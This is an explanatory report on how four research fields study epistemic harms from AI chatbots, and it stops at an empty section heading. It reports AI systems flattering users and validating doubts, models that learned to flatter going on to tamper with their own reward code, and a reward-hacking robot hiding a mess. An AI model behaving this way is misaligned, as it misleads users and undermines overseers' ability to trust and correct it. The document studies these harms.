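# How AI Safety, Misinformation, Ethics and Human-Computer Interaction Research Divided the Study of Epistemic Harms

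## What are epistemic harms, and which fields study them?

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability, alone or together, to form well-founded beliefs and make their own judgments. AI chatbots can cause it by producing falsehoods, arguing skillfully, flattering their users, or doing so much of people's thinking that they fall out of practice. Four research communities study it: misinformation research, fairness and accountability research (often called AI ethics), human-computer interaction, and technical AI safety. These communities developed separately and tend to focus on different parts of the same harm.

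### One belief, four sets of questions

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, learned in 2024 that he had chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a blood cancer that often progresses slowly. That August his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. By their next meeting, Riley was convinced that his disease had turned into a rare, aggressive form, known as Richter's transformation, and that the treatment would make it worse. His scans and blood tests showed no sign of this transformation. According to *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, Riley was in "constant conversation" with AI tools, above all Perplexity, a search engine that uses AI to write answers with citations.

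Joe often read the papers that the tools cited and tried to check them. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of generative AI, had spent most of a year warning him. When Ben sent the Perplexity report to two of the researchers whose work it cited, one of them found percentages that looked invented and a summary of his own study that he could not recognize. Both advised Joe to listen to his oncologist. Joe still resisted treatment for some months, began it when he was already frail, and died in December 2025. Ben Riley writes in *The role of AI in the death of my father* that he does not think AI killed his father, who feared hospitals and might well have found another paper to rely on. Most cases of this kind carry the same uncertainty, because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

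A misinformation researcher would start by asking which statements in the report are false and who spread them. The false statements are fairly easy to identify here, but the way they spread is unusual, because a program wrote the text for a single reader, who then forwarded it to his doctor.

Fairness researchers would ask whom the system harmed and who is accountable. Perplexity's chief executive has promised answers that people can "actually trust", and after the death a spokesperson expressed sadness and restated the company's commitment to accuracy. The researchers would ask whether that response is adequate and to whom the company owes an answer. They would also ask whether people like Riley, who had become skeptical of doctors after decades of unexplained illness, face more risk than others.

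Researchers in human-computer interaction would study the interface and how Riley used it. People tend to trust a paragraph with citations under it. Riley did check the report, but checking made him more certain of it, and he texted his son one of the cited papers as proof that it contained no "hallucination", the usual word for a fluent falsehood from a language model. These researchers would ask whether he would have responded differently if the interface had shown an estimate of uncertainty or suggested that he take the report to his oncologist before acting on it.

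A technical safety researcher would ask what the company trained the model to do. Developers commonly refine a language model by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, and people may rate agreement above correction. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for roughly this reason. WCBI's *These people turned to ChatGPT for information* quotes the company as saying that the update "aimed to please the user", to the point of validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. Riley's case may have had nothing to do with flattery, since a tool that merely summarizes badly could have produced the same report.

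### What makes a harm epistemic

A false belief alone is not enough to count as an epistemic harm. Everyone holds some false beliefs, and people drop many of them when they see better evidence. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI can influence how people form and revise beliefs in ways that diminish their epistemic agency, their capacity to manage their own beliefs. Riley's case fits this description because he did not change his mind for months, even though three doctors contradicted the report.

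The definition includes the words "alone or together" because a technology could damage a community's shared knowledge, or the way it weighs evidence, while leaving every individual about as well informed as before. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow sense of epistemic agency, in which a person examines her own beliefs, from a broad one, in which people add to shared knowledge or change how a community weighs evidence.

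The definition also does not mention falsehood. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the strongest claim here, that a finished answer with no trace of doubt or conflict leaves the reader passive even when it is accurate. Stated so broadly, the claim implies that encyclopedias cause epistemic harm too. It is more plausible for chatbots, because people also ask them questions that no encyclopedia answers, such as whether to take a particular drug.

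Philosophers also use the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone as a knower, for example by disbelieving a patient because of her accent. Such injustice can be a form of epistemic harm, but this report covers a wider range of harms, including those that don't involve prejudice.

### Four kinds of harm

False content is the most familiar kind of epistemic harm. It includes the invented percentages in Riley's report, as well as sabotage. Marchal and colleagues describe attackers who plant misleading material where an AI system will retrieve it and pass it on.

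Persuasion is a separate matter because it can work with true content. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which researchers had chatbots argue for particular candidates. The chatbots relied largely on politeness and evidence, much of it accurate. This may be harmless, since someone who changes her vote because she has learned something relevant is using her judgment. Persuasion becomes harmful when whoever runs the system selects true facts to serve his own purpose and the user cannot see the selection, or when the system produces more arguments than she can weigh. Harmful and harmless persuasion are hard to tell apart, and fact-checking cannot distinguish them.

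Another kind of epistemic harm is overreliance with loss of skill. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgment or another source would have been better. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy*. In January 2026 she began to cut her seizure medication on a schedule the chatbot had drawn up. She expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Wan died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her parents have sued OpenAI, as Rosenbluth reports in *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*. The chats also contained falsehoods and flattery, so one case can involve several kinds of harm. But this case shows overreliance because Wan accepted the chatbot's reassurance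 despite her own doubts, when she had a neurologist who would have told her to stop cutting her medication.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to see in a single transcript. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, call it deskilling and connect it with cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a device. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give a small example in which a tutoring chatbot, in a lesson on *The Great Gatsby*, gave the green light at the end of Daisy's dock one settled meaning. The interpretation was reasonable, but a student who receives it has not practiced making one. People who are out of practice are presumably worse at noticing bad answers, which makes further overreliance more likely.

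The last kind is convergence, in which many people's views drift toward the same few. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it monoculture, and Marchal and colleagues call it homogenization. If most people consult systems whose developers used overlapping data and similar objectives, any leaning in those systems is repeated across millions of conversations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", a phrase that reasonable people read differently. If every district did this, one reading would apply everywhere without anyone having argued for it. This can happen without any answer being false or any user noticing a loss, but it still harms the group, which catches its errors partly because its members disagree. Justice Everywhere's *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* lists fewer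 challenges to orthodox views as a worry, whether or not those views are true.

Marchal and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that a personalized assistant could isolate each user in a silo. Both dangers reduce a person's exposure to unfamiliar views.

A system-level epistemic harm comes from how a single capable, widely used AI system behaves with many people, not from a single false message. Convergence is the clearest example. Another would be an update that made ChatGPT flatter every user.

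### The four fields

Misinformation researchers study false or misleading content, who spreads it, how it travels and how it affects beliefs. Disinformation is deliberate misinformation. Psychologists were already studying rumor in the 1940s, but the present field took shape after the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election of 2016. It draws on psychology, political science, communication and computer science, and its work appears in general science journals and specialist ones such as the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Its researchers run survey experiments, follow posts through social networks and test remedies such as warning labels. They usually study claims that can be checked and the accounts that spread them.

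Fairness and accountability research studies discrimination, power and responsibility in automated systems. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both date from 2018 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers look for bias in data and models, determine where legal and institutional responsibility lies, and argue for involving affected people in design. They typically study systems already in use and the groups those systems affect.

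Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use, understand and are affected by computer systems. The field and its central conference, CHI, both date from the early 1980s, when computers were reaching non-specialists. HCI researchers build prototypes and watch people use them, interview users, and run experiments that give two groups different versions of an interface. They study the person and the machine together, usually while the person is trying to finish a task.

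Technical AI safety began with philosophical worries about machines far more capable than people, which Roytburg and Miller associate with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into engineering questions such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers in the field train and probe models, build benchmarks, attack systems to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) and try to understand how models work internally. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Safety researchers study the model and its training objective. Roytburg and Miller remark that they see a badly specified objective where ethics researchers tend to see a social system reproducing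 old inequities at scale.

### The claimed-territory explanation

A technical safety agenda lists the technical problems that AI safety researchers think people should work on. For a long time, these agendas included little about epistemic harms. The claimed-territory explanation is the hypothesis that researchers left these harms out because other fields were already working on them.

Dividing the study of epistemic harms among these fields seems somewhat plausible at first. An influential taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which Chalkidis and Søgaard summarize, has separate headings for misinformation and human-computer interaction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which safety and ethics researchers split the work in a similar way, with one side taking fairness and the other alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

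The principle of neglectedness, which favors problems that receive little effort, could also have justified the split. Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and they have strongly influenced AI safety. They count neglectedness as a reason to work on a problem because an extra researcher usually adds more where few others are working.

The explanation is true only if researchers left these harms out of their agendas because other fields were studying them. Showing that the agendas omit the harms and that other fields study them would not establish this, since the researchers may have had other reasons, or none. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute companies' and technical researchers' neglect of deskilling and addiction to, among other things, weak commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying such harms early.

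Whether the resulting division of labor was efficient is a separate question. Safety researchers might have reasoned as the hypothesis supposes and still left a gap, for instance if the people who study false beliefs cannot change how a company trains its model. Or they might have ignored the subject for poor reasons while others covered it well. Whether the problem looks neglected depends largely on how finely one divides it. Many researchers study misinformation, but hardly any of them may be studying how one chatbot's habits affect the judgment of everyone who consults it, even if that effect could be classed as misinformation.

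## What have technical safety agendas said about epistemic harms?

Technical safety agendas have tended to leave out epistemic harms or to include them only where they could contribute to a catastrophe. Of six agendas published between 2015 and 2025, two do not mention epistemic harms, two exclude most of them and two include them. This sample is small and omits the research priorities that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Singapore Consensus set out in 2025.

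An agenda's scope statement lists the problems the agenda is meant to cover and sometimes names who should work on the rest. An agenda can exclude a harm by not mentioning it, by declaring it out of scope, or by assigning it to a named field. Only the last of these is direct evidence for the claimed-territory explanation.

### The accident agenda of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from designing an AI system badly. They illustrated five research problems with one mishap each, all involving a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, close its eyes so that it sees no mess, throw away a phone because nobody has time to check every decision, try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or apply what it learned in an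 office to a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" declares strong support for "work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" before turning to accidents. Near the end, it lists six related problems: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. It also credits neighboring communities, such as the engineers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance software and the nonprofits that worry about superintelligence. Neither misinformation nor human-computer interaction appears in these lists. The nearest entry is abuse, which covers people using machine learning to attack or harm others. A disinformation campaign could fit there, but the paper's examples are an open letter on autonomous weapons and a program that breaks into websites.

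*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists six related topics that other researchers were studying and describes work on them as urgent and promising. Its entry on fairness, for example, cites six publications. The list has no entry for false beliefs or persuasion. This may be partly because the paper came out in June 2016, and the present field of misinformation research took shape only after that year's Brexit referendum and US election. But HCI was already an established field that had held its own conference for more than thirty years.

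"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to discussing epistemic harm in two passages. The first describes a desirable agent as one that would pursue its reward without "trying to manipulate human behavior". The second considers a cleaning robot whose work is too expensive to supervise properly. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. In practice, the designers might have to settle for whether the user seems happy at first sight, and the robot can then earn its reward by hiding the mess. The same mechanism, applied to answers, is the usual explanation of why chatbots flatter users, but the paper used it to explain why an office might be left dirty.

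### Why advice looked safe

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* states that systems which only output a recommendation to users, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". It contrasts these with systems that control something directly, such as industrial machinery, which can cause damage that people may be unable to correct or oversee. This distinction explains much about the paper's choice of problems.

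The premise is that a person checks the system's output before it can do harm. If a speech system transcribes a word incorrectly, the user notices and fixes it. Harm then requires both the system and the person to fail. If a system gives one bad recommendation in a hundred and its users catch nine out of ten of those, one recommendation in a thousand does harm. If the users come to trust the system and catch only half of the bad recommendations, five in a thousand do harm, even though the system is as accurate as before.

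The premise therefore holds only if the system does not alter its users' judgment. It leaves out harms that change the person who is supposed to do the correcting. Persuasion, flattery, overreliance and loss of skill all work this way, and none of them requires a machine that can move physical objects. Joe Riley stuck to the report's advice for months, even though he had the cited papers in front of him and doctors who disagreed with it.

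The premise also directs attention to single recommendations. It therefore misses convergence, which gives an individual user nothing to correct.

The sentence is hedged with "typically" and "relatively", and it comes from a passage on why growing autonomy makes safety research more pressing. The paper adds that safety problems can exist without autonomy. The sentence was a reasonable description of the speech systems of 2016, which people didn't ask about things like whether to cut down on seizure medication. It became a poor guide once the most widely used AI systems were ones that mainly talk.

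### A broader list with the same gap

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) do not discuss epistemic harms in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Magazine* had published in 2015, even though their list of priorities extends far beyond engineering. The list was the basis for an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. They ask which jobs machines will take and whether a basic income would help. They also ask who is liable when self-driving cars save many lives but still kill some people, whether weapons can obey humanitarian law, and how to protect privacy when machines can interpret phone calls and emails. They call on economists, lawyers, political scientists and ethicists to contribute.

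The agenda does not list how AI might affect people's beliefs. Its closest item is control, which covers how to divide tasks within teams of people and computers, and when a vehicle should hand the wheel back to its driver. HCI researchers study such questions, but the agenda includes them as ways to keep a person in command of a machine and does not mention what happens to that person's judgment over time.

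Russell and his coauthors could have included flattery in their technical categories. By "validity" they mean making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which dumps the dirt out and collects it again. A chatbot rewarded for approval has the same defect. They warn more than once that their examples are not exhaustive, so we can infer little from the omission about how important they thought the subject was.

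### An objection from real accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of the five problems on the 2016 list with real cases. They object that the list describes accidents from the designer's perspective and misses how systems fail once people use them. Their workshop paper is dated 2024 but cites nothing later than 2020, so it predates ChatGPT.

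For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, which companies were testing on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the Autopilot software could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it but was not ready to. The investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause, along with the driver's poor understanding of the system's limits.

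Raji and Dobbe use Netflix as an example of negative side effects. The company faced a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes side effects as things the designer failed to foresee. Raji and Dobbe respond that a company may know about a side effect and accept it because the harm falls on other people. They say screen addiction, especially among the young, had not changed companies' decisions because it carried less legal risk.

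Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that IBM built on its Watson system. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug succeeded in a small trial that included four lung cancer patients, doctors revised their treatment guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. No physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients before the program closed.

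Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study engineering practice and real deployments and consider everyone a system affects, as well as whether it does what its designer intended.

The Tesla and Watson cases have opposite implications for the premise about recommendations. Watson only gave advice, and its users rejected it, as the premise predicts. But those users were oncologists, who had the training to see what was wrong with it. The Tesla driver was supposed to be supervising the car but had come to trust it too much. How much protection a human check offers seems to depend on who is checking and how used to the system they are, at least as much as on whether the system can act by itself. Raji and Dobbe do not draw this conclusion, and they do not discuss misinformation or persuasion. They also cover privacy, underpaid labor and the climate, but they address belief mainly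 through the driver who misunderstood his car.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately limited its subject to accidents and endorsed work on the other topics. It also said that general methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing, or designers' attention to how each system might fail. And the woman in Tempe would probably have lived if the car had recognized her, however badly Uber managed its drivers. These points are a good defense of the paper's list, but not of its sentence about recommendations, because that sentence makes a claim about which systems can do harm, and choosing a narrower subject does not make the claim true.

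### Extinction as the boundary

In 2020, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* set its scope by the severity of a failure rather than its type. It examines 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction. Critch and Krueger chose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. In the preface they write that they "also neglect many non-existential safety and social issues", and that the omission is "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance".

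They also leave out futures in which people survive without flourishing, partly to avoid a debate about what counts as one. This would exclude a society that survived with badly damaged judgment, unless the damage also made extinction more likely.

Critch and Krueger use "human enfeeblement" to mean that people become physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them or interfere with them. They describe how people who had lost the ability to make good decisions might then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. They suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect any widespread decline. They also point to existing research on how the internet and other media affect health, but note that much of it is observational, which makes it hard to turn into policy.

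They list enfeeblement again as a possible side effect of successful safety research. If researchers learn to build an AI system that reliably serves one person, she will probably give it more of her tasks, and her own abilities may weaken. On this account, an AI system can do exactly what its user wants and still cause epistemic harm, so better alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

Critch and Krueger's agenda is also the only one of these to refer a problem related to epistemic harm to a named field. They worry that society may fail to discuss extinction risk from AI sensibly, because of false alarms, party politics, secrecy among researchers, or the subject's association with science fiction. They propose no technical research on this, but write that "social science research in this area might be valuable". This only weakly supports the claimed-territory explanation, because they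 do not say that social scientists were already working on the problem, and the problem is how people argue about AI rather than what chatbots do to their users' beliefs.

### Two agendas that made room

A year later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explicitly included epistemic harms in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They warned that people monitoring a machine-learning system may "unduly defer to models and cede too much control", and called for models that do not state falsehoods or spread misinformation. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper, so at least some of those who wrote the narrower list had no lasting objection to a wider one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws the same contrast between the two papers, noting that the later one extends safety to monitoring and to the larger setting in which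 people use a system.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) keeps the four headings of the 2021 paper: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Under systemic safety, it lists "ML for Improving Epistemics" next to cyberdefense and cooperation between AI systems. In a table that scores problems from one to three, the entry gets two for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability.

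The neglectedness score is only weak evidence against the idea that safety researchers considered the subject already covered, since seven of the twelve problems in the table have the same score and the accompanying text describes the ratings as a rough sketch. The entry's name also suggests a remedy. In the 2021 paper, systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI systems. Research under that heading might help officials make better forecasts without examining how an ordinary chatbot affects its users.

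### Severe harm as the boundary

Google DeepMind's agenda also limits its scope by severity, but sets the threshold lower than extinction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for systems that match the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They say that other risks matter too, but address only "severe harm", meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. Their reason is that severe harms need different methods, because it would be too dangerous to wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent the next.

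This reasoning suits flattery fairly well. OpenAI, for example, noticed that its April 2025 update flattered users and withdrew it. The reasoning suits loss of skill much less well, because the decline may take years to notice and may be hard to reverse by then.

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas:

- Misuse, in which a user sets out to do harm.
- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, for any cause that one could in principle find in the model or its training.
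- Mistakes, in which the system does not know that its output will do harm.
- Structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Technical safety agendas address misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary testing should keep most of them from becoming severe, and structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

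The agenda treats persuasion as a form of misuse. Its concern is that bad actors could make political persuasion cheaper or more effective and destabilize democracies, or hold manipulative conversations with many people at once without tiring. It notes that most publicly known cases of misuse so far involve manipulating information, for example through political deepfakes. Its general strategy against misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, which makes sense against a propagandist but does not help if the persuader is the company's own assistant, talking to a customer who means no harm.

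The authors classify flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as a form of misalignment. In one experiment they describe, a user asked a model to comment on an argument and said whether he liked it. The model's verdict agreed with the user's 80 percent of the time. They suggest this happened because human raters had given better marks to answers that matched their own views. They also cite experiments in which models that had learned to flatter occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward. They are therefore interested in flattery partly as an early sign of worse behavior, as well as for its effect on the person flattered.

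Other epistemic harms are harder to place. A falsehood that the model cannot recognize as false is a mistake, and so out of scope. Loss of skill involves no malicious actor and no malfunction, because the user gets the help she asked for and the developer meant her to have it. If several companies' models lean the same way, the resulting convergence looks like a structural risk. If one model dominates, correcting it might be enough, and its leaning would resemble the biased loan decisions that the paper counts as misalignment. Even then, the harm would have to be severe to fall within scope. The paper defines severe harm in terms of "incidents", a word that fits a cyberattack better than the gradual loss of a skill.

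The same paper does consider how AI affects ordinary people's thinking when it describes AI's benefits. It predicts that assistants will act like "cognitive prosthetics", helping users understand complex theories and make sense of conflicting information, and it cites a study in which access to an AI assistant improved people's forecasts. The benefit and the harm could both be real, since a person may forecast better with the assistant but worse after losing access to it.

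### The agendas compared

This table classifies each agenda by its scope statement or, if the agenda includes epistemic harms, by the relevant entry. The last column notes anything that doesn't fit the class. No agenda assigned the whole subject to another field, so that class has no row.

| Year | Agenda | Class | Wording | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Russell and colleagues | Silent | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | Asks how to divide tasks between people and computers |
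| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Silent | "in this document we discuss another class of problem" | Mentions manipulation of human behavior in a clause |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Set aside, nobody named | "we also neglect many non-existential safety and social issues" | Covers loss of skill; suggests social science for debate about AI risk |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Included | "humans may unduly defer to models and cede too much control" | Concerned with people who monitor systems |
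| 2022 | *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | Included | "ML for Improving Epistemics" | Presents machine learning as a remedy |
| 2025 | Shah and colleagues | Set aside, nobody named | "we limit our scope in this paper to severe risks" | Covers persuasion by bad actors, and flattery |

Some of these placements are debatable. The 2025 agenda could count as "included", since misalignment is half of its program and flattery is one of its examples. Different passages in the 2020 agenda would justify any class except "silent".

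Both agendas that don't mention epistemic harms appeared before the public had chatbots that could hold a long conversation, while every agenda in the table from 2020 onward mentions at least one such harm. The two earlier agendas may have covered only the AI systems that researchers could see or foresee at the time, such as a cleaning robot in 2016.

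## What does misinformation research cover, and where does it stop?

Misinformation research covers false or misleading messages that someone spreads to an audience. It is much less useful when there is no false statement to check, no sender to identify or no public record of what people read. Most of the field is also younger than the earliest safety agendas, so its existence can hardly be the reason those agendas left out epistemic harms.

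### A field that grew after 2016

For *False memories to fake news* (2026), Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers with the word "misinformation" in their titles, abstracts or other catalogue data. They found 118 from 2011 and 3,380 from 2023. About twenty times as many appeared from 2017 to 2023 as from 2011 to 2015.

These totals exaggerate the size of the field, because many authors use the word "misinformation" only in passing. An article on preventing heart disease, for example, complains about it in one sentence. About half of the 13,339 papers had no authorship links to the rest. But the growth was real, since *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) shows the same spike after 2016 using different keywords.

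The best-established misinformation research before 2016 was about memory. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others had shown that misleading details can alter what a witness remembers, for example by making them remember a stop sign as a yield sign. This research became important in the "Satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when leading questions and dubious therapy produced false memories of ritual child abuse and courts convicted innocent people. An AI researcher looking for colleagues in early 2016 would have found these psychologists, some public health researchers and a few computer scientists. Research on online falsehoods and politics was only beginning.

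This had changed by 2020, when Critch and Krueger set most epistemic harms aside. *Bibliometric analysis of fake news indexed in Web of Science and Scopus* (2022) covers 1,776 publications from one of these databases and 1,056 from the other, all dated 2020 or earlier. Safety researchers could have left the subject to misinformation researchers from about then on.

### Sender, message, channel, audience, effect

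Most misinformation researchers work from the same model, in which a sender puts a false or misleading message into a channel and an audience receives it. The researchers then measure what the audience believes.

Suppose an account posts that a vaccine causes infertility. Fact-checkers establish that the claim is false. Network scientists trace who reposted it. Psychologists show the post to half the participants in a study, ask all of them how likely the claim is to be true, and compare the two groups' answers. They might then repeat the experiment with a warning label on the post.

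Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think this model came partly from Loftus's research, in which a questioner plants a false detail in one witness's memory. Their evidence is fairly thin, since few of the newer papers cite the older ones, but the model is easy to recognize either way.

It also lets several disciplines work on the same problem. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) maps 1,521 works on disinformation and finds that their intellectual roots follow disciplinary lines. The groupings are loose, but most fit clearly into the model. Historians study propagandists, journalists check messages, and computer scientists build programs to detect fake news. Psychologists try to prepare the audience through "inoculation", showing people a weakened form of a misleading argument before they meet the real one.

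The model is hard to apply to millions of messages because nobody can check them all. Many researchers therefore count a post as misinformation if it links to a website known to be unreliable. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that this method misses posts without links and treats everything on those websites as false. They quote guidance from the Allied command in the Second World War: "never tell a lie which can be discovered." Propagandists who followed this advice would rarely appear in the data.

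They also complain that the field pays little attention to who designed social media and why they designed it as they did. Social media companies appear in this literature mainly as partners who might install a detector. This gap is bigger for chatbots, because the company that designs the product also trains the model that writes the text.

### From detecting fakes to writing them

Misinformation researchers used language models largely to detect misinformation. *A Bibliometric Mapping of Transformer Based Misinformation Detection* draws on 3,637 Scopus records about detection with transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. The records were retrieved in March 2026.

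Researchers also worried that the same models would write propaganda. The best-known early analysis is *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience. Goldstein and his coauthors expected language models to make such operations cheaper, which would attract new propagandists and let existing ones do more. They also expected the messages to be harder to spot, since a program can word every post differently, and foresaw chatbots that would talk to targets individually.

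"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" sorts possible countermeasures by whether they would intervene when a company builds a model, when it gives people access, when the content spreads, or when a reader forms a belief. This adds the AI developer to the field's usual account of how misinformation spreads, but the sender is still a human propagandist. Disinformation researchers and employees of an AI company wrote the report together, so the fields were not isolated from each other.

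### Does cheaper misinformation matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that three fears about generative AI were overblown: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and personalize it.

On quantity, they replied that misinformation was already abundant and that most people consumed little of it. Those who consume a lot usually look for it and can already find more than they could read. An extra million false articles will change little unless more people want them or some channel puts them in front of new readers.

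On quality, they pointed out that propagandists could already make convincing fakes and often succeed with crude ones, such as an old photograph with a new caption. On personalization, they noted that tailored political messages tend to have small effects and that a propagandist still has to get each message to the right person. Simon said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* that the aim was to add "some healthy scepticism" rather than dismiss all concerns.

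The 2024 elections were the first big test. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the predicted outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. This supports Simon and Altay's argument, since many people had predicted a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence against small effects, which are very hard to detect among the many other influences on an election.

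In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to write its articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This supports Goldstein's prediction about costs, but it does not refute Simon, Altay and Mercier, because publishing more articles does not necessarily persuade more people.

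The argument about supply assumes that people who spread a message have to find an audience for it. A chatbot's developer already has one, because people choose to open the chatbot and ask it questions. The argument also relies on mass persuasion being difficult, and the best evidence on whether a chatbot makes it easier came from an experiment designed to fight misinformation.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

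Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as control or certainty, and that facts would therefore do little to change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard a good enough answer to their particular reasons.

They ran two main experiments with American adults recruited online. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only the 2,190 people who described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

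The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of conversation. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's reasons and tried to refute them over three rounds. In the control group, it discussed cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated the same sentence again afterwards.

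Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Each is a drop of about a fifth from the treatment group's starting level. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the treatment group were below the midpoint of the scale after the conversation, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Even if everyone who did not return had reverted to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories also declined, by about 3 points.

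The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model did not significantly reduce belief among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, but there were too few of them to say much more.

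Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that most participants still believed the theory afterwards and that the needs behind their belief remained. The data support his first point, since nearly three quarters of the treatment group in the first experiment stayed at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. But a fall in belief of this size that lasts for two months is hard to reconcile with the theory that facts do almost nothing to change conspiracy beliefs.

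### What later experiments found

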